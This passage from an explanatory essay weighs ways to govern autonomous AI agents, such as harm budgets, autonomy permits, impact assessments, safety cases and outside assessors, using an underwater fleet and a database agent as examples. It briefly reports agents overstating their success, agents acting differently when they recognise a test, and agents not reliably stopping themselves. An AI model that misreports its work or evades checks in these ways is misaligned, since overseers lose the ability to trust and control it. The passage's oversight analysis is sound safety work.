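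The budget lacks an agreed unit of harm. Damaging two square metres of similar seabed is roughly twice as bad as damaging one, but a wrong bank account number can do far more harm than a thousand misspelt street names. The company could weight each type of record or set separate limits, but it would have to decide how much each type matters. A cap on spending is easier to check, though it doesn't cover lost privacy or trust.

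*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports the share of runs with side effects, which doesn't require a unit of damage. This measure counts a run that damages one file the same as one that damages thousands. Across 16 models, side effects occurred in 1.5% of ordinary runs and 25.2% of runs where the testers added a hazard involving a boundary. The agents also overstated their success in 27.4% of the ordinary runs, so the company should keep a separate log of what changed instead of relying on the agent's report.

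If the company accepts a 1% chance of any side effect in 100 nights, it can allow a chance of 1 in 10,000 a night. The 1.5% rate is 150 times too high. Demonstrating the lower rate would take about 30,000 runs without a side effect. A company can do these on copies of its systems far sooner than an operator can complete 300 missions at sea. The copies would have to contain realistic hazards, and an agent that recognises the test may behave differently.

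### Permits based on autonomous operation

A regulator could approve either agent through a permit like the one Osogami proposed in 2025. An applicant would submit a list of the actions the agent may take without a person, the longest sequence of actions it may take, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. For the underwater fleet, the daily permission to collect would be the limit on autonomous operation.

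Osogami's proposal allows a regulator to count only actions that have tangible effects outside the agent. The regulator could count each time a vehicle touches the seabed, or go further and limit the area disturbed. This answers much of the objection that the number of actions is a poor measure of harm, but the regulator still has to decide which effects to include.

Osogami proposes that agents working together share a single limit, so that 20 vehicles could not each claim a full allowance. He has no solution for agents that combine their efforts by chance. He also suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, but acknowledges that making sure it stops is an open problem. The fleet's design puts the counter and the expiry of permission in separate software so that it doesn't depend on the agent to stop itself.

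### Algorithmic impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment applies the idea of environmental assessment to software. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before using an automated decision system. The answers place the system in one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. The levels depend partly on whether the effects are likely to be reversible and how long they may last.

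Such an assessment is hard to write for an agent that chooses its own steps, because nobody knows in advance what it will do. A software update may also make any predictions out of date. The developer can instead assess the worst outcome the limits allow. For the fleet, this is the loss of one square kilometre of seabed life, plus a 1% chance of damage in a closed zone. That assessment stays valid after an update if the limits still hold.

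This answer is weaker for the database agent. An assessor can state that the agent may change 1,000 records, but the harm depends on which records it changes and how. The company would first have to narrow the agent's permissions until the worst outcome was clear enough to assess.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an assurance case, like those COSPAR suggests for icy worlds, whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for the most advanced AI systems. For the underwater fleet, the main claim would be that the chance of entering a closed zone is at most 1%. Supporting claims would cover the accuracy of the position sensors, the monitor's failure rate and the reasons to think it fails independently of the agent.

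OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because it is difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when new abilities emerge in complex ways. The paper's guidelines cover training, whereas the fleet's operator would need a safety case for one mission.

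In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case merely to justify a decision it has already made. They criticise existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release, when a developer may argue that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument that it is safe.

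Feakins and colleagues would keep the method but start the case at the design stage and update it until the system is retired. The fleet's designers would then have to consider shared failures before choosing the monitor, when they could still give it a separate sensor, instead of only recording the weakness after the vehicles were built.

OpenAI's guidelines include some protection against safety that exists only on paper. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team writes a dissenting report on flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, much as the vehicles stop collecting when their permission expires.

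These reviewers all work for the company whose project they may stop. Outside assessors could reduce that conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, publication and disputes. An outside assessor of the underwater fleet would need similar access to the monitor's software before launch. After recovery, the assessor should open the sealed recorders before the operator can alter them.
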